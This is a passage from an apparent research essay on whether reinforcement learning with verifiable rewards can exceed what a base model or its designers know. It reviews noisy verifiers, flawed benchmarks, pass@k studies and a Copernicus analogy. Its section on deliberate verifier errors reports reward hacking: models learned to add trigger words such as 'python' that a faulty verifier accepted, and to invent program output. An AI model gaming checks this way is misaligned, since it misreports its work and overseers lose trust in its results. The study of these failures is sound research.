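$R_e$ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and $G$ measures how closely the clinician's formula agrees with that sum. Their product, $G R_e$, is the accuracy of the clinician's formula, 0.31 on average. $R_s$ measures how consistently the clinician follows the formula, and $C$ measures any insight that the formula leaves out. With an average $R_s$ of 0.77, inconsistency cuts the 0.31 to about 0.24, and insight adds back about 0.05. The formula is therefore slightly more accurate than the clinician, because the clinician's inconsistency lowers accuracy more than the insight raises it.

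The advantage disappeared when Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to the average correlated 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency, so the formula had little left to correct. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about how much a piece of information matters, a model of their judgements will weight it wrongly too. A weighted sum fitted directly to the diagnoses reached a correlation of 0.46. The citation-trained judge, which learned from the pooled reactions of whole scientific fields, is much like a formula fitted to the average.

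Two things limit the comparison with RLVR. The diagnoses were also clinicians' opinions, although these clinicians presumably knew more about the patients than a questionnaire shows. And a language model with billions of parameters can memorize a clinician's odd verdicts about particular patients, which a formula with 11 weights cannot do.

### Later precedents

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play nine video games without access to the score. Each program began by imitating a human player. An annotator then compared pairs of clips less than two seconds long, and a neural network trained to predict the annotator's preferences supplied the reward. In two of the nine games the program surpassed the human player, which imitation alone can't be expected to do.

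This result is weaker evidence that human feedback can produce superhuman performance than people sometimes claim. In most of the runs, the annotator was a program that consulted the game's true score. When Ibarz and colleagues used human annotators instead, the results were similar in most games and clearly worse in three. In Enduro, the one game where the trained programs beat the human in every condition, the human had played rather badly.

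OpenAI researchers studied a related question in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023): whether supervision from a weak model can bring out the abilities of a stronger one. They hoped that the strong model would already have much of the knowledge needed for the task, and so would learn what the weak model's labels were meant to teach rather than copy their errors. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes two ways the strong model can outperform its teacher. It can correct some of the wrong labels, and it can extend what it learned to cases that the labels covered poorly.

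*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its weak teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. A student that copies every label therefore has no guaranteed advantage. According to the paper, the teacher must also be reasonably accurate to begin with, and too much training makes the student overfit the teacher's errors. RLVR runs often repeat the same questions many times, so a model trained against a faulty answer key could well overfit the key's errors too.

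### Training with deliberate errors

Experiments with artificial noise mostly agree with the derivation. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming exercises and added random errors to its rewards, with new errors drawn for each group of attempts. At noise rates up to 20%, the model finished within one percentage point of a model trained on clean rewards, and at 30% within about two points. The confidence intervals were wide enough that the true drop in performance could be larger.

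Egashira and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of random and recurring errors. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built errors into an otherwise perfect verifier. Because a program can always compute the true answer to these sums, they could track the models' real accuracy as well as their reward.

| Error built into the verifier | What happened in training |
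|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in one common format | Slower learning while the model dropped the format |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy rose, then levelled off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy rose, then levelled off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy fell almost to zero |

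False rejections did little lasting harm even when they were systematic, because the model could avoid the format that triggered them and still give the right answer. False acceptances did more damage. When the verifier rewarded near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all attempts then earned the same reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

The model learned to use the keyword, even though a right answer earned the full reward without it, because the keyword guaranteed that reward. If the model gets the arithmetic right 60% of the time, it earns 0.6 on average without the keyword and 1 every time with it. The effect on accuracy depends on what else the model writes when it uses the keyword. A model that begins with "Certainly" can still do the sum properly. With "python", the model learned to write a short program and then make up its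 output, because it couldn't run the code. In one example it gave −33.054 when the right answer was 79.637.

The verifier's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the verifier initially accepted very few wrong answers. They also tested a recurring false acceptance that the model could hardly exploit, and it only delayed learning.

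One result from Cai and colleagues doesn't fit the simple theory. In one of their tests, the verifier accepted wrong answers 20% of the time and rejected right ones either 5% or 45% of the time, depending on the format. The sum of the error rates, $a + b$, was never above 0.65, so right answers should have earned more on average than wrong ones. Yet training lowered the model's average score on six sets of mathematics problems from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with a correction for the noise raised it to 31.9%.

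The noise may not explain all of this difference. The verifier in this test always gave identical responses the same verdict, so its errors didn't average out as they usually would. The correction also bypassed GRPO's normalisation of the rewards, and Egashira and colleagues consider such a correction to be effectively a change in the learning rate. Still, the result is a useful caution that a particular training run can go wrong even when $a + b$ is below 1 and the average reward therefore favours right answers.

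Cai and colleagues also compared two real verifiers, a program that checks final answers and a small language model acting as judge. All four models they trained did worse with the judge. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 12.6% to 15.9% with the program but fell to 8.7% with the judge. Language-model judges accept more wrong answers than answer-checking programs do, as happened on MATH-500, and a model in training could often discover what leads a judge to accept them. Cai and colleagues cite research in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a statement about solving the problem step by step.

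### Faulty tests that developers really use

Researchers who plant errors in a verifier control how easy those errors are to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies the effect of ordinary errors, using the tests supplied with MBPP, a popular set of short Python exercises. Each exercise has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. A later project added about a hundred more per exercise. Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests and another with only the added ones, kept everything else the same, and specified the main analysis in advance.

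The weaker tests made little difference to performance on new exercises. After 400 steps, the models trained on them were 0.20 percentage points behind, and Zhang could rule out a gap larger than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. But their rewards during training were inflated by 8.37 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. In many of the other cases, the extra tests were faulty or the exercise was ambiguous.

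The share of these wrong programs was about the same in the first steps as later on, and it had not grown after twice as many steps. Premise 2 implies that it should have kept growing. The base model was already writing the same wrong programs before training.

A likely reason is that the bugs had little in common. The three tests for one exercise might miss negative numbers, while those for another miss an empty list. A program that fails on negative numbers gets no extra reward on other exercises, so the model has no general trick to learn, as it did in the keyword experiments. These errors are more like scattered typing mistakes than like the belief about price rises. However, Zhang used small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and makes no claim about larger ones. A more capable model might notice that the tests rarely cover unusual inputs and stop handling such inputs.

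Some faults in common verifiers follow a pattern. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers for mathematical answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. The best verifier accepted 95.2% of the rewritten answers and the worst 53.8%. Xin trained no models, but judging by the results of Egashira and colleagues, most of these false rejections should only delay learning, since a model can learn to leave out the full stop.

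One of the four also wrongly accepted every answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The program allows a relative error of 0.01%, and 10,001 is within 0.01% of 10,000. The right answer still earns the full reward, so this fault doesn't pull a model away from it, but it removes any reason to prefer 10,000 to 10,001. In the earlier notation, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1 for these near misses, so $a + b = 1$.

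### When the experts' key is wrong

Mistakes are also common in tests and answer keys that experts have carefully checked. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, with unit tests that check whether a model has fixed them. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of 138 audited problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. The audit covered problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

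The most common fault was a test that required details the problem description didn't ask for. In one problem, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix failed unless it happened to use that name. In other problems, the tests checked for extra functions that the description left out. The audit covered problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, but 82 flawed problems alone would be about one in six of the 500. Zhang also cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified and a similar collection in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

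OpenAI used o3's failures to choose which problems to review, but people found the flaws. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked whatever they flagged. A model's failure on an impossible test doesn't show that the test is wrong. Passing can also be a bad sign, because the model may have already seen what a faulty verifier expects. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, which it had apparently learned about from the software's release notes.

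Models played a larger part in correcting FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems with stored answers, run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems and other experts reviewed them. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI later put the known uncorrected errors at 2% and allowed for 10% to be cautious.

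Both figures were far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and had people check them. It released the corrected version on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 out of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that models' scores rose after the correction, while their ranking stayed much the same. The old answer key had probably been rejecting some right answers.

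If a model finds a real error in an answer key, it has exceeded the key's designers on that question, at least until they check its objection and agree. Epoch hasn't said which model it used or how much of the work people did, so it isn't clear how many of the 147 problems are examples of this.

The review is weaker evidence about RLVR, because a model that reads a problem alongside its official answer can object to the answer, while a model in training only has its attempt marked wrong. If developers had trained a model on the old key, GRPO would have penalised some of its right answers. A model could still learn good mathematics from a key with errors in 42% of its problems if the errors were unrelated to one another, because no other consistent method would match the key more often than correct mathematics would. Nobody has published an analysis of whether FrontierMath's errors had a pattern.

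Developers can't count on the training run to reveal such a pattern either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that reward can rise while correctness falls, and that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers a verifier accepts. They propose auditing some of the answers separately and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, this reduced the accepted errors and made the model right more often. The auditor must know something that isn't built into the verifier. Auditors who also believe that a 10% rise and a 10% cut cancel out will approve the wrong answer of £100 for the coat.

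## Whether training reaches answers the base model could not

According to premise 3 of the ceiling argument, a trained model can find only answers that the base model could already produce. That limit can keep the model from learning mistakes in an answer key, but it would also keep the model from learning right answers that it never produces.

In experiments since 2025, ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has mostly made models reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally, and the models have often lost some of their rarest solutions. But some models have learned to solve problems they had failed in a hundred or more attempts before training, usually when researchers gave them partial credit or a little teaching.

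### The base model's limit and the designers' limit

Premise 3 is about what the base model can produce, while the ceiling argument's conclusion is about what the designers know. A model can exceed either limit without exceeding the other.

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. There are 25 primes below 100, so a base model that picks one at random has a 2 in 25 chance of giving a factor. It can do this even if none of its designers has factored 8,051. If they reward any guess that divides the number, training will soon make the model give a factor almost every time. The trained model gives only answers that the base model already gave, but its designers have learned a factor they didn't know.

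Conversely, training can take a model past its base model's limit without taking it past what its designers know. For example, a small model might first manage long division during training, which is something its designers already know how to do.

So even if premise 3 is completely true, it doesn't follow that a model is limited to what its designers know. That conclusion also requires that a base model never produces a right answer its designers don't know, no matter how often it is sampled. This is false, because even random guessing can produce such an answer. It is still worth testing whether the base model limits what training can reach, because that limit would determine how far training alone can take a model.

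### What ideal training would do

Many versions of RLVR subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the base model. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, give the general form. Let $q(y)$ be the base model's probability of answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ the trained model's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training tries to maximise the average, over the trained model's answers, of

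$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. (Wu and colleagues write $\beta^{-1}$ where this formula has $\beta$.) The best possible distribution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{q(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective. The average becomes $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

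If accepted answers earn 1 and rejected ones 0, training multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,026. If the verifier accepts 1% of the base model's answers, the share after training is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 22{,}026}{0.01 \times 22{,}026 + 0.99} \approx 99.6\%.$$

| Share accepted before training | Share accepted at the optimum |
|---|---|
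| 1 in 100 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% |
| 0 | 0 |

An answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, which is the strictest form of premise 3. But at the optimum, the model can still solve every problem the base model could, since the accepted answers to each question only become more likely. When a model can no longer solve some of those problems after real training, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as the small number of attempts or changes learned on one question that affect another.

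Developers can also loosen the penalty. ProRL, Nvidia's recipe for unusually long training, periodically replaces the base model in the penalty with the current model. With $\beta = 0.1$, each replacement would allow the odds of an answer to grow by another factor of 22,026. An answer that began at one in a billion could reach 33% after two rounds and 99.99% after three. Others drop the penalty, as Yue and colleagues did in most of their own training runs.

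### Why almost zero is often as bad as zero

A language model almost never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. It gives each possible next word a score $s$ and converts the scores to probabilities in proportion to $e^s$, which is positive for any finite score, so every finite text has some probability, as Wu and colleagues point out. The exceptions come from the sampling rules. In their tests, Yue and colleagues sampled at each step only from the most likely words that together made up 95% of the probability, so an answer that needed a word outside that set could never appear.

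Taken literally, premise 3 rules out almost nothing, because a base model could in principle write a proof that mathematicians won't find until next century. The practical limit is the number of attempts. If a proof depends on 200 choices and the model makes each one correctly half the time, the chance of producing the whole proof in one attempt is $2^{-200}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. The model would not find it in any feasible number of attempts, and a group that contains only failures gives GRPO no learning signal.

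*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that four training methods, two of which estimated the value of intermediate steps, never earned a reward on a task the base model never solved, although the researchers ran two of them about five times as long as the others. All four methods solved the task in a setting where the base model succeeded about 20% of the time.

The formula for the optimum treats each question separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. Successes on easier questions can therefore make a solution more likely on a question where every attempt has failed. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports this in an artificial world where a model had to learn to switch to a different action after failing. If too few groups of attempts contained a success, training only strengthened the base model's habits. With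 more such groups, the model learned to switch and also did so under other rules. Near the threshold, chance determined the outcome, so a single run could mislead. These models had at most 85 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### Measuring reach with pass@k

To test premise 3, researchers need to measure what a model can produce in many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

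$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test has two problems. Training raises the success rate on problem A from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers the rate on problem B from 0.01 to 0. The averages over the two problems are:

| k | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.510 | 0.500 |
| 64 | 0.737 | 0.500 |
| 256 | 0.962 | 0.500 |

With one attempt, the trained model does nearly three times as well. From eight attempts onward, the untrained model is ahead because it eventually solves problem B, which the trained model never solves. The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants a single answer, but someone with a proof checker and the budget for many attempts might prefer the untrained one.

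In practice nobody knows $p$, so researchers sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out what share of all possible sets of $k$ answers includes at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With 4 correct answers in 1,024 samples, the estimate of pass@256 is 0.68. Finding no correct answers doesn't prove that the model can't solve a problem. After 8,192 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

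### More reliable but narrower

Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion on six sets of mathematics problems, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every set as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set, Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Tests on programming and on questions about images gave similar results.

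They also trained the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters themselves and followed its scores on 821 new competition problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

A base model of the same size solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once. A version that another group had trained solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. But in a sample of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved one that the model it started from had not.

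Wu and colleagues went up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and 16,384 on some logic puzzles. They counted the problems that each model solved at least once, before and after RLVR:

| Model | Solved by both | Gained in training | Lost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
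| Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these changes must be due to luck. A model with a success rate of 1 in 8,192 on a problem has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 attempts, so a problem can look lost or gained even if training changed nothing. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, and losses outnumbered gains in all eight comparisons that Wu and colleagues made.

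The ProRL result is notable because its developers had presented long training as a way to extend the range of problems a model can solve, and four of the eight also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*. ProRL kept an advantage over its starting model on three kinds of puzzle, even at the largest number of attempts tested. On other tasks, training mostly made the model more reliable. On hard graph-colouring problems, ProRL v1 gave a correct answer on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

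The number of attempts during training may explain part of the limit. *BroRL* (2025) continued training a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. The model's mathematics score fell with 16 attempts per question, but the model improved steadily with 512, as one would expect if the missing solutions were rare rather than absent.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A base model may get credit in these tests for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the correct answers a base model reaches only after many attempts are lucky guesses. It proposes a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and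 the written reasoning are correct.

They applied the stricter measure to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. The base model still caught up by ordinary pass@k, but by the stricter measure the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems up to k = 1,024. The difference was especially large on the 2025 problems, which came out too late to be in the base model's training data. There was little difference on two easier sets and none on Minerva.

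Wen and colleagues also explain why training should improve reasoning that the verifier never checks. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and unsound reasoning with probability $\beta$ (a different $\beta$ from the one in the penalty). A verifier that checks only the answer is then a noisy verifier of the reasoning, with a false rejection rate of $1-\alpha$ and a false acceptance rate of $\beta$. The condition from the last section, that the two rates add to less than 1, becomes $\alpha > \beta$, so training favours sound reasoning whenever it is more likely than unsound reasoning to reach the right answer. Training may not favour sound reasoning on a problem where a common mistake gives the right number.

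Guessing may not explain the whole pattern. Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter language model judge each solution's reasoning several times, and checked only some of its verdicts by hand. Yue and colleagues read their base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school arithmetic problems and for 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. Those samples are small, but the programming results are stronger evidence, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests. On balance, Wen and colleagues have shown that pass@k exaggerates what a base model can do on hard contest problems with short answers, though they tested only one pair of models, and only in mathematics.

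### Problems the starting model never solved

The clearest evidence against premise 3 comes from puzzles that no model can have seen. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The paper introduces a small programming language for the game and a set of new puzzles. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each.

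Training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, as premise 3 implies. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. Training with this reward also stalled after about 100 steps, when fewer than 1 program in 10,000 was fully correct. But when they then switched back to pass-or-fail, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, then suddenly found a method that worked. By the end of training, it solved all the test puzzles.

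Partial credit, like the graded reward for packing hexagons, worked because the model could learn which failures were better. On a harder family of puzzles, the model never wrote a fully correct program even with partial credit. Practice on other puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were related to the target puzzles. Practising first on puzzles about colour patterns led to near-complete mastery, while practising first on puzzles that treated colours as binary digits did not.

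In a second experiment, a model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on one complication at a time, such as a moving box or gravity, it solved several new combinations of them 60–70% of the time, up from almost never. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as a ball that repeats its path exactly. So training taught the model to combine skills in ways it couldn't before, but not to invent a new approach.

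*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found a similar gain in another controlled setting. The base model could not practically reach complete solutions to the hardest problems even in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it reliably reached them within 16. Training the model to imitate its own successes improved it faster at first, but those gains levelled off while reinforcement learning kept improving the model.

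These results count against premise 3 but not against the ceiling argument's conclusion. A competent programmer could write the factory programs, so the trained model exceeded its base model's limit without exceeding its designers.

Researchers have had some success with ordinary mathematics too. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round they sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems the model could barely solve or narrowly failed to solve. They trained the model to imitate a teacher model's solutions to 20 of these, then continued with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, there were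 538 cases in which the starting model failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these, but failed to solve 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

Much of the improvement may come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues found that training a model to imitate a stronger one extends the range of problems it can solve. Wu and colleagues trained one model in two ways on the same dataset. On Minerva, the version that imitated worked solutions solved 67% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 55% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Sixty teacher solutions is a small number, but the main comparison includes no model that received them without reinforcement learning, so the two effects cannot be separated.

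Some of the starting scores also look too low. One of the five models is the DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge AIME solutions, yet here it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. If the test settings lowered its scores, for instance by cutting off long answers, some of the improvement could come from learning to work within those settings.

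### From small open models to the 2026 frontier

Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, because RLVR is expensive. This hasn't changed much. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on eight processors. Yue and colleagues' longest run in the table above also involved less than a tenth as much training as *DeepSeek-R1*, about 460,000 scored answers compared with 5.3 million.

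A small model's failure may therefore be weak evidence about a large one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters under the same training. The larger ones learned faster and more steadily, and their lead in success rate widened during training. Wu and colleagues counted far fewer lost problems for the models with 14 billion parameters than for the one with 1.5 billion, but the larger models also gained fewer, and their developers had used different recipes.

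None of these studies tested a frontier model. The developers of the leading closed models generally don't release the base models, so outsiders can't sample them thousands of times and compare them with the trained models. Without that comparison, even an impressive result doesn't settle premise 3. The Navier-Stokes proof, for example, doesn't show whether the base model could have found it given enough agents and attempts.

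### Can a model learn from its own output?

Information theory seems to offer a more general argument for a limit. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, which its authors submitted anonymously to a 2026 conference, examines it for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses scores the language model's output. Let $X$ be what people really prefer, $Y$ the choices they made, and $Z$ the final model. If the model learns about $X$ only through $Y$, then

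$$I(X; Z) \le I(X; Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reward model can't add to what the choices reveal, and neither can text that the language model generates itself. It should therefore be at least as good to train the language model on the choices directly. The paper proves that the two routes give the same result under idealised conditions, chiefly that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences.

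In practice, using a reward model works better than learning directly from people's choices. In one experiment, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters learned to summarise posts. After it trained directly on people's choices, GPT-4o preferred its summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time, and a second pass through the same data raised this to 52.2%. Training a reward model on those choices instead, and using it to rank the language model's own summaries, raised the figure to 59.3% with no new human data.

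They explain this by arguing that a verifier can be simpler to learn than a solution. Learning to recognise a good summary takes fewer examples than learning to write one, and training against the verifier then narrows the search to models that do well by a simple standard. They support this with the finding that a small reward model chose among a much larger model's summaries about as well as a large reward model did.

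If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than writing. For two-word summaries, the reward model raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. It gave no improvement in another test, where the score depended on how closely a summary matched the words of a hidden reference, so a judge would have had to memorise the references. The researchers tested five other explanations and found evidence against each, though they acknowledge they can't rule them out completely.

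These experiments didn't use RLVR, but the explanation applies even more strongly to a rule verifier, which the designers write down, so it doesn't have to be learned. The rule for checking factors of 8,051 takes one line. The factors contain no new information in the information-theoretic sense, because the number determines them. This sense of information leaves out the work of calculating, as does the usual logic of knowledge, under which a chess player already knows whether White can force a win. So a model can find an answer its designers didn't know even if its own output creates no information.

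Outcome verifiers add outside information, but slowly. An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, and if only 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the average is about 0.0015 bits. Even at one bit each, 5.3 million verdicts would total only 0.66 megabytes, far less than the text a base model learns from. This fits the finding that RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, though a single bit can be valuable if it shows which of two methods works.

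The information argument is strongest when the verdict depends only on opinion. If a panel of doctors would rate a model's answers about a new drug the same way whether or not the drug works, their ratings contain no information about whether it works, no matter how many answers the model generates.

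## Scientific revision, where the standard of success changes

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published a theory in which the Earth and the other planets go round the Sun. For decades it was not clearly better than the old Earth-centred theory at predicting where the planets would appear in the sky, which was the main job of astronomy. Training a model only to make those predictions would have done little to favour the new theory.

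Cases like this are the hardest test of premise 4 of the ceiling argument, which holds that a verifier changes only when its designers learn something new. Some discoveries change what scientists want from an answer, so a verifier written beforehand may measure the wrong thing. By contrast, someone who finds a wrong entry in an answer key can correct it and leave the rest alone.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* (2026) that judging a theory can take decades or centuries, that experiments often fail to rule out rival theories, and that the better theory may at first make worse predictions. He is answering people who expect AI to be unusually good at science because scientific claims are verifiable and RLVR works best where verification is quick. If he is right, developers can't easily reward a model for a big conceptual breakthrough,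 because nobody can recognise one when it appears.

His longest delay concerns the Earth's motion. Aristarchus proposed in antiquity that the Earth goes round the Sun. In that case nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones during the year, an effect called parallax, and Patel writes that the Greeks dismissed the idea because they saw no shift. Friedrich Bessel first measured one in 1838. (Patel puts Aristarchus in the second century BC, but he lived in the third.)

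Astronomers still waited a long time for good evidence that the Earth moves, but it came a century before Bessel, from an effect that nobody had been looking for. In 1729 James Bradley reported that stars appear displaced in the direction of the Earth's motion, much as vertical rain seems to slant towards a moving driver. The Earth moves at about 30 km a second and light at 300,000, so the displacement is about 0.0001 radians, or 20 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The parallax that Bessel measured was only about 0.3 arcseconds.

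A reader commenting on the essay argues that reinforcement learning needs a fixed objective, while "science is the discipline of editing the objective". Unlike the objection about delay, this one would apply even if every experiment took a minute. Copernicus is a better example of delay than of a changing objective.

### A verifier from 1543

Suppose someone in 1543 had built an outcome verifier for theories of planetary motion. A theory predicts where Mars will be on a given night, an observer measures its position, and the reward is the negative of the error in degrees.

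The historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich compared almanacs based on Copernicus's theory and on Ptolemy's, the Greek theory it challenged, with modern calculations of where the planets were. He found errors of about the same size, and both could be wrong about Mars by several degrees. This contradicts Patel, who calls it well known that Copernicus's theory was less accurate and says Ptolemy's had accumulated corrections for millennia. Gingerich found that the older almanacs still used essentially Ptolemy's own construction, without the legendary extra circles. Copernicus's theory sometimes did better. When Jupiter and Saturn passed close to each other in 1563, Tycho Brahe noticed that the older tables had the date wrong by about a month and the Copernican ones by a few days.

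The verifier would therefore have scored the two theories almost equally. Suppose a model makes two attempts with each theory. The Ptolemaic attempts miss by 2.0 and 2.4 degrees, and the Copernican ones by 2.1 and 2.3. The mean error is 2.2 and the standard deviation 0.158, so GRPO gives the Ptolemaic attempts advantages of +1.26 and −1.26 and the Copernican ones +0.63 and −0.63. The advantages average zero for each theory, so training would favour well-chosen numbers within either theory without favouring one theory over the other.

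Tycho later proposed a compromise in which the planets go round the Sun while the Sun goes round a stationary Earth. No quantity of planetary positions could have separated a Copernican theory from its Tychonic twin. Let $\mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{p}$ be the positions of the Earth and a planet as measured from the Sun. For Copernicus, an observer on the Earth sees the planet in the direction $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{e}$. For Tycho, the Sun is at $-\mathbf{e}$ from the Earth and the planet is at $\mathbf{p}$ from the Sun, so its direction is

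$$-\mathbf{e} + \mathbf{p} = \mathbf{p} - \mathbf{e}.$$

The two always earn the same reward.

Copernicus offered a better explanation of why planets sometimes appear to stop and move backwards. In his theory, Mars seems to reverse because the Earth is overtaking it. Ptolemy had to give each planet an extra circle, or epicycle, and time it to match the Sun. Patel considers this the one good reason to prefer Copernicus in 1543, though he notes that Tycho's scheme has the same advantage. A preference for simple theories would not have settled the matter because, as Patel points out, Copernicus had to add small circles to replace one of Ptolemy's devices that he disliked on principle.

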